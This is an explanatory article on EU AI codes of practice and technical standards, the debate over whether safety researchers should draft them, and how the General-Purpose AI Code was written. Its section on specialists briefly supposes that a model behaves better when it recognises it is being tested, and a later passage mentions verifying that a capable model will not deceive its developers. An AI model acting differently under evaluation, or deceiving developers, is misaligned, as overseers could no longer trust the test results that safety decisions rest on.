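# Safety researchers' time spent drafting standards and codes of practice for AI

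## How codes, standards and guidance come to bind AI developers

Laws on artificial intelligence tend to state duties in general terms and leave the detail to other documents. In the European Union these are mainly codes of practice and technical standards. Elsewhere, government guidance serves much the same purpose. Companies that build AI models read these documents to learn what a regulator, a customer or a court is likely to expect of them. Writing them well requires knowing how models fail and how to test them, and safety researchers have much of that knowledge. These researchers work on technical AI safety (getting models to behave as intended), model evaluation (testing what models can do and tend to do) or the governance of severe AI risks. Some of them have spent months on drafting. People in the field disagree about whether that is a good use of their time, and the answer depends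 partly on how much force the documents have.

### One duty and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other companies' products. Some duties apply to every provider, meaning a company or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

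Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models. One is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples including lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

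An engineer would struggle to carry out that duty from the sentence alone. It does not specify which tests to run, how small the chance of a model helping someone make a pathogen must be before release, or whether the company may do all the testing itself. From 2 August 2026, fines for getting it wrong can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). The company wants to know what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator needs something to check the company against, so somebody has to write down the details.

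For general-purpose models, the document that does so is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which providers can sign and then use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns the duty into a procedure. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. This sets out tiers of risk, the criteria for calling a risk acceptable, the safeguards that each tier calls for, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release it works through four steps:

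1. Identify the systemic risks that the model poses.
2. Analyse each one, with model evaluations among other methods.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

It must then reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if, say, a serious incident suggests that the safeguards no longer work.

A regulator can check most of that, but the Code leaves some of the hardest judgements to the company, which defines its own risk tiers and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories must also develop "appropriate" scenarios of how each risk might arise, but they decide, and have to justify, how many to develop and in how much detail. Drafters therefore choose both what to require and how much to leave to the company's discretion.

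### What each document does in law

A harmonised standard has the greatest legal force. It is a European standard that the European Commission requests from a standards body (an organisation that writes standards by formal consensus) and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take its product to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission explains in its answers on AI standards that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator who suspects a breach has to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a company that follows a standard on record-keeping still has to show by other means that its human oversight is adequate.

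Harmonised standards are the strongest kind of document, but those now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring or safety components in machinery. None yet exists for general-purpose models, which include the highly capable models that worry some researchers.

The Code of Practice carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. But under the Code's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory that follows every measure has a good case but could still be found non-compliant.

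The Code also needs official endorsement. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, the Commission judges whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. That power might have turned a voluntary text into something close to a rule for everyone, so its removal makes the Code slightly more voluntary.

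Under *Article 56*, the provision on codes of practice, the Commission may issue common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Act provides a similar substitute, called common specifications, for standards that are late or poor. Officials can therefore write the detail themselves if outside experts decline to write it or write it poorly, so a researcher who stays away does not prevent the rules from being made.

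Government bodies publish national guidance to explain or recommend, but it has no legal force of its own. One example is the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Guidance acquires force when a binding document refers to it. A legislature can offer a legal defence to companies that follow a named framework, a customer can require it in a contract, and a public agency can require bidders to follow it. In the EU, the amended AI Act allows national authorities to give guidance and advice on how to apply the Act, particularly to smaller companies.

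Guidance from the body that enforces a law carries weight even without such a reference. The European Commission says its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are "not legally binding" but "will guide enforcement". A company may read the AI Act differently, but it risks having to defend its reading to the authority that imposes the fines.

### What happens to a provider that does not sign

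The European Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations". That is formally correct, since the obligations come from the Act, no provider has to sign, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. It must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, so a company that has rejected the Code may well end up explaining, measure by measure, where and why it departs from it. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models so that officials can evaluate them, because the AI Office will understand less about how the company works.

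Regulators treat signatories more gently. The AI Office focuses on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies get these benefits only for the chapters they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

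The word "voluntary" therefore understates the pressure on companies, though it is hard to judge by how much. The guidelines mostly describe what the AI Office may do, and a request for information is little burden to a company if nobody has time to study the reply. When the chairs who wrote the safety chapter finished their work, they warned that the AI Office needed many more technical staff and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A well-advised company could conclude that some extra correspondence is less burdensome than the Code's commitments, although the possibility of fines has made that choice riskier since August 2026.

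The pressure also falls on very few companies. The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic risk duties. This narrow reach is a drawback for a researcher working on a clause, but the companies it covers build the models that safety researchers worry about most.

### Five ways for a researcher to take part

The most direct way is to write the text as an appointed chair. For the Code, the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter. The nine included two safety researchers in the sense above, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the governance researcher Markus Anderljung, and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake. The chairs decided the wording of the drafts and the final version. Their text gained legal effect only after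 the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate, and it affects a company's commitments in practice only if that company signs. Very few researchers will have this option, because places are scarce and the AI Office fills them.

Standards committees have more seats. The European committee for AI standards is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Experts apply to join through their national standards body. Members seek consensus on the wording, and the national bodies vote on the result. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only if it is cited there.

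An expert can also work on international standards in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, where the member countries' standards bodies again have the final vote. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, so a paragraph agreed in SC 42 may end up with legal effect in the EU. However, the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management systems because the aims and definitions of the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the AI Act's requirements.

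Sending written comments takes far less time, and people can do it without being appointed. The drafters decide what to do with the comments. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs report that they refined the commitments and measures after a thorough review of comments on the previous draft. Organisations comment as well as individuals. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* lists the non-profit among the nearly 1,000 stakeholders who helped to develop the Code. The difficulty is the number of comments. The Commission reports over 1,600 written submissions, which would be more than 120 for each of the 13 chairs if divided evenly, in addition to 40 workshops. A comment that offers usable replacement wording is presumably more likely to change a clause than one that states a general concern, but the total does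 not show how many of either kind did.

A researcher can also take a job in a government institute, or go there on loan from a university or company. The options include the AI Office, NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Staff draft, test and advise, while the agency's leadership, and sometimes a minister, approves what it publishes. The chairs' closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited the UK institute as a model for recruitment. The institute had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates for technical staff and speeding up its hiring. Such a post gives a researcher influence that a chair loses once the Code is published, because the AI Office interprets the Code, can issue guidance to clarify it,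 and will review it at least every two years.

The last way for researchers to influence the rules is to publish work that drafters copy, though they have no say in what drafters take or how they use it. Published research can also affect what the Act and the Code require after the drafting is over. Article 55 requires evaluations with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and signatories of the Code accept that their measures will often have to match or exceed the state of the art. The Code also mentions literature reviews as one way for a company to gather information about a risk. A better test for dangerous capabilities could therefore change what a company ought to do without any amendment to the text, if the company, and ultimately the AI Office, accepts that the test is now the state of the art. It is harder to establish how often drafters have taken a method from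 a paper. The Code's opening commitments cite the articles and recitals of the Act on which they rest but no research, so a reader cannot easily trace a clause to the study that may have inspired it.

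## Four views on whether safety researchers should draft rules

Safety researchers can contribute to drafting in ways that range from sending a written comment to taking a full-time government post. People who agree that the rules matter still disagree about which of these, if any, is worth a safety researcher's time. Few of them hold only one view. Peter Cihon, who wrote the fullest early case for taking part, also argued for hiring specialists and for writing some standards outside the official bodies. Most of the literature covers institutional questions, such as which body should write which document, so individual researchers have to work out for themselves what to do.

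### Researchers should take part themselves

Rules for AI are coming whether or not safety researchers help to write them. Cihon (2019) started from that point in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. By January 2019, SC 42 and the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, already had AI projects under way, and the US and Chinese governments had both named international AI standards as a priority. Cihon expected other countries to follow, because a country whose rivals write the international standard may have to change its own regulations to match. He cited the US machine tools industry as a warning. It did not try to shape the global standards for its products and then shrank under foreign competition, while the German and Italian industries took part and stayed strong. Many other things could explain that difference,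 but the committees will keep working as long as governments believe that staying out is dangerous.

If the rules will be written anyway, it matters what they leave out. Companies send people to write standards that help them sell across borders, but they gain much less from standards on how to run risky research safely. Cihon found that the work at ISO mostly served market efficiency and the work at the IEEE mostly addressed ethics, while the leading AI organisations that worried about severe risks were "conspicuously absent". Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Cihon thought researchers could skip some standards, such as those for self-driving cars, since nobody wants a standard that endangers their own citizens or customers.

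Cihon also urged people to get involved early. In 2019 SC 42's work was preliminary and had attracted little political attention. That can change, as it did with mobile phone standards. By the time of 5G, valuable patents and national industries depended on the standard, and the US government blocked a foreign takeover of the chip company Qualcomm out of concern that China would gain influence over it. A safety researcher who joins at that stage has to compete with governments protecting their industries.

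Turning up does not guarantee influence. Adapting a list from the scholars Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, Cihon named four things that a participant needs:

- technical expertise in the subject of the standard
- money for fees and staff time
- timely information about what the committee is doing
- institutional knowledge, meaning a grasp of how the procedure works and how to use it

Cihon judged that AI researchers already had the expertise and the money but lacked the information and the institutional knowledge. They could gain both by joining the national committee that mirrors SC 42. In the United States, anyone materially affected by the work could join, for between several hundred and several thousand dollars a year. Members could then seek appointment to one of the working groups that write the text. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it used the same system,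 placing experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. But Microsoft could afford several seats, and a researcher who joins one national committee should expect much less influence.

More recent appeals have concentrated on Europe. In StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, participants in JTC 21 say they are "urgently looking for experts" on the accuracy and robustness of AI systems for a standard meant to help companies with high-risk systems obtain the presumption of conformity. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, says in its guide *AI standards* that industry sends the vast majority of the experts who draft AI standards, and asks civil society groups to redress the balance. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues called for safety experts and AI researchers to take part in any process that writes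 standards for the most capable models. Anderljung later worked on the Code's safety chapter.

In a comment on the forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society on a vast scale), Cihon has since observed that standards have difficulty influencing the leading companies, which are the ones safety researchers worry about most. Standards usually raise the minimum by spreading what the best companies already do to everyone else. A sceptic in the same discussion argued that a standard may only slow down careful developers, because careless ones will ignore it and any developer careful enough to be safe will have to do more than any standard requires.

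Both objections are strongest against voluntary standards with a wide audience. They apply less to the EU Code of Practice, because its safety chapter addresses only a handful of companies, all near the frontier of AI development, and is backed by the AI Act's fines. Someone who favours taking part could concede the point about ISO and still defend spending months on the Code.

### Specialists should draft, and researchers should supply them

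The two requirements that AI researchers lacked, timely information and institutional knowledge, have little to do with AI. People acquire them by following a committee for a long time. One of the 50 standards experts interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. A researcher who joins for one standard and then returns to the laboratory has little further use for that knowledge, but a full-time specialist can use it on later standards.

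This view also assumes that someone other than the researchers can present their findings, which is often true. A specialist can read a dozen papers on testing, phone the people who wrote them, and bring the results to one meeting. If the researchers all went themselves, each of them would have to learn the drafting procedure.

Cihon recommended something close to this for leading AI companies, which would build a lasting capacity to follow and take part in standards work, either in-house or through a partner organisation. Large companies may already employ standards staff, but those teams tend to deal with products and may have little to do with research. The later comment describes how dedicated staff could watch the standards bodies and, when something relevant comes up, invite a researcher to a single meeting or circulate a draft for researchers to comment on. Cihon's reason was the opportunity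 cost of drafting, meaning the most valuable other work a researcher could do in that time. Individuals could do the same for the wider field, and Cihon gave the example of Tony Barrett, who had done so with NIST.

Some organisations already do similar work. MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, contributes to ISO standards and asks its members for up-to-date knowledge to use in that work. The AI Standards Lab turns research on risk management into text that standards committees can use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has explored ways the EU might help civil society take part in JTC 21, such as a central hub and more grants for individual experts.

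But MLCommons explains its presence at ISO with the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", and a researcher who relies on a specialist is not in the room. Suppose researchers find that a model behaves better when it recognises that it is in a test. The specialist proposes a clause requiring tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. A company's delegate offers "realistic test conditions, where practicable" instead. Someone who ran the experiments would probably know whether tests that meet the weaker wording would still catch the problem, but the specialist may not, and may accept it to get the clause through. A committee that works for two or three years at least gives the specialist more time to go back and ask the researchers than a faster process would.

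Somebody also has to pay the specialists. Large companies can pay for their own, and ANEC reports that industry already sends most of the experts, so a researcher who leaves drafting to specialists may be leaving it to the companies' specialists. The view is much more convincing where an independent organisation can pay someone to take part in drafting for years.

### Researchers should work where documents appear quickly

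An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and its drafters have to reach consensus. AI companies update their models far more often. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that traditional standards bodies are the wrong place to write down the newest methods for testing AI, and that better ones exist.

They distinguish a standard, which gives guidance on rules and processes, from a technical specification, which sets out detailed technical requirements. For an ordinary product, the standard may be enough. If it gives a shipping container's dimensions and required performance, a manufacturer can build one and test it. Advanced AI needs a technical specification as well. A standard can require a company to evaluate its model for a certain risk, but the company still has to know which test to run, and that kind of detail goes out of date.

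They would therefore have standards bodies take "trailing-edge" issues, where practice has largely settled, and write mainly process and management standards that an auditor can certify. New evaluation methods and other "leading-edge" technical questions would go to business consortia and government AI safety institutes, which employ highly technical staff and can publish quickly. The standards bodies could then rely on those groups' specifications for the detail.

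Roberts and Ziosi considered letting the newer organisations replace the standards bodies altogether. Something similar happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards prevailed over ISO's. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect at all. Companies have much less reason to cooperate on a standard that protects other people from harm, so such a standard needs outside pressure. The traditional bodies can supply some through their ties to governments and their certification schemes. Roberts and Ziosi also considered having the standards bodies speed up, but thought this would weaken the consensus procedures on which those bodies' reputation rests and still leave them slower than a consortium or a safety institute.

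Their case study was bias in large language models, and they do not claim that it represents every issue. Part of the difficulty was that countries disagree about what counts as fair. They probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a pathogen. The argument about speed should still apply to severe risks, perhaps more strongly, since Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature area of AI policy. They give no career advice, but one can infer from their argument that a person who is good at designing evaluations should do so at a safety institute or a consortium, and let the standards bodies adopt the evaluations that work.

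*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that the institutes' expertise and funding help make standard-setting better and faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also sees a place for them in this work, but finds that their engagement had so far been fairly limited. Britain's AI Security Institute has since become more active. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists the practices that it thinks companies most urgently need, partly because risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute does not seek to mandate anything, but hopes to work with companies and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

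Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may create another venue. They have discussed an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026 and that the companies are modelling the body on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and that the body would test advanced models before release.

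A document that starts in one of these places can still become an international standard. Cihon called this parallel development and gave several precedents. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language, and Adobe the PDF format, before ISO adopted them. To make such a transfer formally, an organisation applies to the joint ISO and IEC committee above SC 42 to become a submitter of "Publicly Available Specifications". It can then submit a finished text for the national standards bodies to vote on. By 2019 more than a hundred standards had passed in this way. Cihon suggested that Partnership on AI could write AI standards and apply for submitter status, and thought that early trials of new safety processes might go better outside SC 42.

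This route also has drawbacks. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast-track procedures invite corporate capture because the text gets less rigorous scrutiny. They also say that consortia, institutes and standards bodies publish overlapping documents, so a company can choose the one that suits it. The worry is greater with an industry body, whose members would be writing rules for themselves. A researcher there might see companies adopt a new test within months and then drop it once it became inconvenient, unless a law or contract required them to keep using it.

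The division of labour also depends on someone taking work from the fast organisations to the slow ones. MLCommons and Partnership on AI have formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak. A researcher at an institute who writes an excellent specification may still need a specialist with a committee seat to take it to a standards body.

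### Research should come first

The case for putting research first is a reconstruction. Several authors argue parts of it in print, but none of them goes on to say that safety researchers should stay out of drafting. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a very capable AI system is safe.
2. Rules written now will therefore rest on weak methods, and may keep those methods in use after better ones exist.
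3. Only a few people are likely to find the better methods, and drafting takes up those people's time.
4. They would do more for safety, and eventually for the rules, by staying with their research.

Good evidence supports the claim about ignorance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Most existing standards on AI risk were designed for systems that do one kind of task. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

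Yet a lack of scientific consensus is only one of the three kinds of open problem they identify. The second is that some current safety practices fit badly with established risk management, and fixing that takes people who know both fields. The third is that experts agree on what to do but companies do not do it well. More laboratory research would not help much with this last problem, but a clear rule might.

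NIST, a US government agency, shares the concern about premature rules and warns in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that a standard that gets ahead of the underlying science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The plan sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. NIST judged that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, still needs significant foundational work, and that datasets for testing need more scientific work. It listed methods for testing and evaluation as urgently needed and ready for standards, though it cautioned that some sub-topics need more study first. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with only minor editorial changes.

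So NIST supports the warning about premature standards but does not think all testing must wait. However, its grades cover every kind of AI. A committee may well know how to standardise measuring a hiring tool's error rate but not how to show that a far more capable model will not deceive its developers. People who want research to come first are mostly thinking of the second problem.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue against writing detailed rules too soon. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because many safety practices are "still nascent", Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how companies comply, and more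 specific rules would follow over time. This approach still needs people who can write good principles and judge whether companies meet them. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that expertise urgently, so a safety researcher could reasonably take their paper as a reason to join a regulator.

It is less clear how long a bad rule would last. ISO and the IEEE have procedures for updating their standards, and the Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art measures and is reviewed regularly. These arrangements ease the concern about permanent lock-in, but do less to address the concern that even two years between reviews is a long time in AI.

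The claim about scarce people has the least evidence. The sceptic in the forum discussion suspected that standards would be "a distraction for aligning AGI" (making a future AI with general, human-level abilities pursue the goals that people intend), but did not estimate how much research would be lost. Cihon accepts that researchers' time is valuable. None of these authors counts how many people could make real progress on verifying safety, or how many of them have been drawn into drafting. If the drafters are mostly governance researchers, the loss to technical research may be small.

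Cihon responds that tentative practices are better than none. Many AI developers in 2019 had advanced ambitions but no focus on safety, and even an incomplete standard might give them somewhere to start, provided that nobody mistook it for proof of safety. One suggestion was a checklist on which researchers would record, before starting a project, a precise specification of what the system should do, the measures they had taken to make it robust, and their methods for checking it. Cihon wanted work on how to apply safety procedures at scale to proceed alongside the technical research, but concedes that a standard for measuring AI capabilities cannot come before the fundamental science. The later comment proposes regularly surveying experts on which safety practices are mature enough to standardise, which would settle part of the dispute with little effort.

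Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher who was then a member of JTC 21, gave a different answer to a commenter who had raised the verification problem. Holtman argued that a committee can decline to agree. If its experts cannot find any evidence-based way to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard will give that system no way to comply. The lack of evidence then counts against the developer, who has no weak test to rely on. Holtman expects the experts to reach this conclusion quickly when a technology is well known to make a system wildly unpredictable. On this account, not knowing how to verify safety is a good reason to have people on the committee who will say that nobody knows how.

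Holtman acknowledges that the AI Act gives a company other ways to sell a system that cannot meet the standard, though all of them involve some expert scrutiny. The mechanism also requires a harmonised standard, which general-purpose models still lack. The Code lets the company set the criteria for acceptable risk, so disagreement among experts does not automatically keep a model off the market. Where companies supply most of the experts, a committee may find it easier to agree on a weak test than to go without one. Holtman's reply is therefore strongest for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and weaker for the general-purpose models that prompted the argument for research first.

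### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

1. How much can a drafter change the text? The case for taking part in person needs the answer to be a good deal, at least for someone who arrives early and learns the procedure. A chair who decides the wording and a single delegate on a large committee may have very different answers.
2. Does the text change what developers do? If standards only spread what the leading companies already practise, even a brilliant clause will do little about the most capable models. The same question hangs over a specification from a consortium that no law refers to.
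3. What does the work cost in research? Those who would put research first need the loss to be large. It depends on how long drafting takes and on what the people concerned would otherwise have discovered.
4. Could somebody else do the drafting as well? Those who favour specialists think that for most of the work somebody could, with researchers on call for the rest.

Combining the answers is more like multiplying than adding, because a researcher achieves nothing by transforming a clause that every company ignores, or by sitting on an influential committee for a year without changing a word. Replaceability affects both the value of the drafting and the value of the research given up for it. A researcher adds little by taking a seat that an equally good person would have taken, but also gives up little by leaving the laboratory if a colleague would soon have made the same discovery.

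## What the drafters of the EU Code of Practice could decide

The chairs of the EU Code of Practice had more control over a text than a safety researcher will get almost anywhere else. They could settle the wording without a formal vote. The changes they made are therefore a rough upper limit on what a researcher can hope to achieve by drafting.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, has given the fullest account of the process. He did not write the safety chapter, and all the chairs have promised confidentiality until July 2030, so outsiders know little about who argued for what. But anyone can compare the final version with the three drafts the chairs published before it, and the second draft came with notes explaining many of the changes.

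### From the first call to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited people to help draft the Code and opened a public consultation on its contents. The Office had first leaned towards working in private. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Office chose a more open process and appointed independent chairs after public and political pressure. The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 responses, and nearly 1,000 people attended the kick-off meeting on 30 September.

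The Office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three each covered one part of companies' duties on systemic risk: identifying and assessing the risks, taking technical measures against them, and organising risk management internally. Each round of drafting generally began with the chairs publishing a text. Participants commented on it in writing and at meetings, and the chairs held workshops with providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament before writing the next version.

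The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, was 36 pages long and mostly set out principles, with boxes of open questions for readers. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions. The chairs had three weeks to deal with them before the 66-page second draft came out on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned readers not to treat an unchanged passage as settled, since "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

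Another 336 submissions had arrived by mid-January. *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (2025) reports that the Commission had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025 but delayed it because the chairs wanted more time. The draft came out on 11 March, and comments closed on 30 March. The AI Act required a finished Code by 2 May. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

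The last stage of drafting was the longest, at more than three months, and the least public. Peukert says written and oral exchanges continued after the third draft, but participants had no fourth draft to comment on. Anyone who wants to know why a clause changed between March and July has to infer the reason from the two texts and from what lobbyists and campaigners published in between.

### What the chairs controlled

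In August 2024, before the AI Office had appointed anyone, Euronews (2024) predicted that the chairs would have a lot of influence as "de facto pen holders". Peukert's account supports this, although the chairs also had to moderate the discussions and summarise the submissions.

Peukert knows of no other non-legislative EU document that officials have handed to independent experts in this way. Under the EU's data protection and online platform laws, the companies concerned or their associations write the codes of conduct. They sometimes hire consultants, but they keep control of the result. Unlike a European standards committee, the Code's chairs did not need consensus. They could adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and Peukert says they did.

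The chairs' power came from how the AI Office chose to organise the work, not from the AI Act, which mentions independent experts only among the groups that "may support the process". The Office could organise the work differently next time.

The speed of the process probably added to that power. Peukert says the member states could not keep up, partly because the AI Board, on which they sit, was only getting organised at the end of 2024. National authorities had no influence, since none was yet operating. Governments mostly looked on, so the chairs, the AI Office and the providers controlled the text.

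Each group of chairs also worked largely independently of the others. The AI Office intended to appoint one chair to coordinate all the groups but never did, and the drafts diverged. Two law professors wrote the copyright section in dense legal language, while the safety section in the third draft ran to 61 pages, with drawings, a glossary and recommendations to the AI Office. The final Code was published as three separately authored chapters. Peukert's experience may therefore be a poor guide to the safety chapter. A researcher who joined the safety group had to agree on the wording with eight other people before considering the views of anyone outside it.

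### What limited them

The AI Office selected the chairs, wrote the consultation questions, planned the rounds and gave legal advice throughout. Peukert says the chairs sometimes drafted in ways the Office or the wider Commission did not welcome, so this advice did not amount to dictation. But the Office could take a subject away from the chairs. The AI Act lists the summary of training content among the matters for a code of practice. The Office wrote the template for that summary itself, presented its preliminary ideas to participants once and let them comment in writing. The template is more powerful than the Code on this subject because every provider has to fill it in, whether or not it signs the Code.

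The drafters also nearly lost the power to define "systemic risk", a question at the centre of the safety chapter. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that material on the term's meaning might belong in its own guidelines. The drafters could then still have written excellent rules on testing, but somebody else would have decided which dangers companies had to test for.

The chairs of the safety chapter mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Whistleblowing may have been one of these. The second draft had a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers. The final safety chapter has none, though it touches on the subject in a measure on healthy risk culture. On the day the Commission published the Code, the chairs said that current law left gaps in whistleblower protection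 and urged the AI Office to open its own reporting channel. They appear to have been asking the Commission for something they could not, or at least did not, write into the Code.

The companies had a different kind of influence over the chairs, who needed them to sign the code. The chairs therefore had good reason to find out early what the companies would refuse, and they could do so at the provider workshops. The companies could not push too hard either, because the Commission could impose common rules if the process failed, a threat that Peukert says applies to every code.

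Formally, the chairs finished the text, providers signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board then approved it. Peukert believes that the real bargaining was over before the signing, and that the text of 10 July already reflected the positions and red lines of all the key actors. Otherwise, he argues, the signing and approval could not have been completed within three weeks.

That is a reasonable inference from someone who was there, but the speed has another possible explanation. The legal duties were about to apply, and both the companies and the Commission needed a usable code by then, even one they disliked in places. The text also didn't satisfy every important company, since Meta refused to sign it. And red lines mark only what a company or regulator will not accept, which may leave the drafters many versions of the text to choose from.

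### External evaluation through four versions

Safety researchers have long wanted people outside a company to test its most capable models before release, because the company has an interest in a good result. The AI Act does not plainly require this, which left the drafters room to decide. Recital 114, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, refers to both internal and external testing.

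The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was broad and vague about independent testing. Companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or an appropriate third party. The whole measure applied "as appropriate", especially to the more severe risks. The chairs then asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

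Five weeks later they had turned this into a conditional rule. Under the second draft, a company needed outside assessors for a given risk in either of two cases:

- It could not provide sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk beyond the models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

A company that looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own assessment, as long as it explained this in its report on the model. A company that used assessors could reject their conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The chairs now specified that qualified assessors needed expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill in running evaluations where relevant, adequate information security and enough independence from the company.

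The duty had become narrower and much clearer. The chairs explained that some groups had asked for stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted external assessment to be voluntary. Providers in particular said that the ecosystem of evaluators was still "nascent", and they feared that mandatory assessment would become a pre-release approval system. To address the second concern, the chairs made the results due only when the company released the model and confirmed that companies did not have to follow the assessors' recommendations.

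The providers probably contributed to the change, but the published texts don't show whether it would have happened without them. The chairs had already raised the immaturity of the evaluation industry in the first draft, before anyone had commented on it. They might have added exceptions anyway, or they might have been repeating something they had heard at a provider workshop held before that draft.

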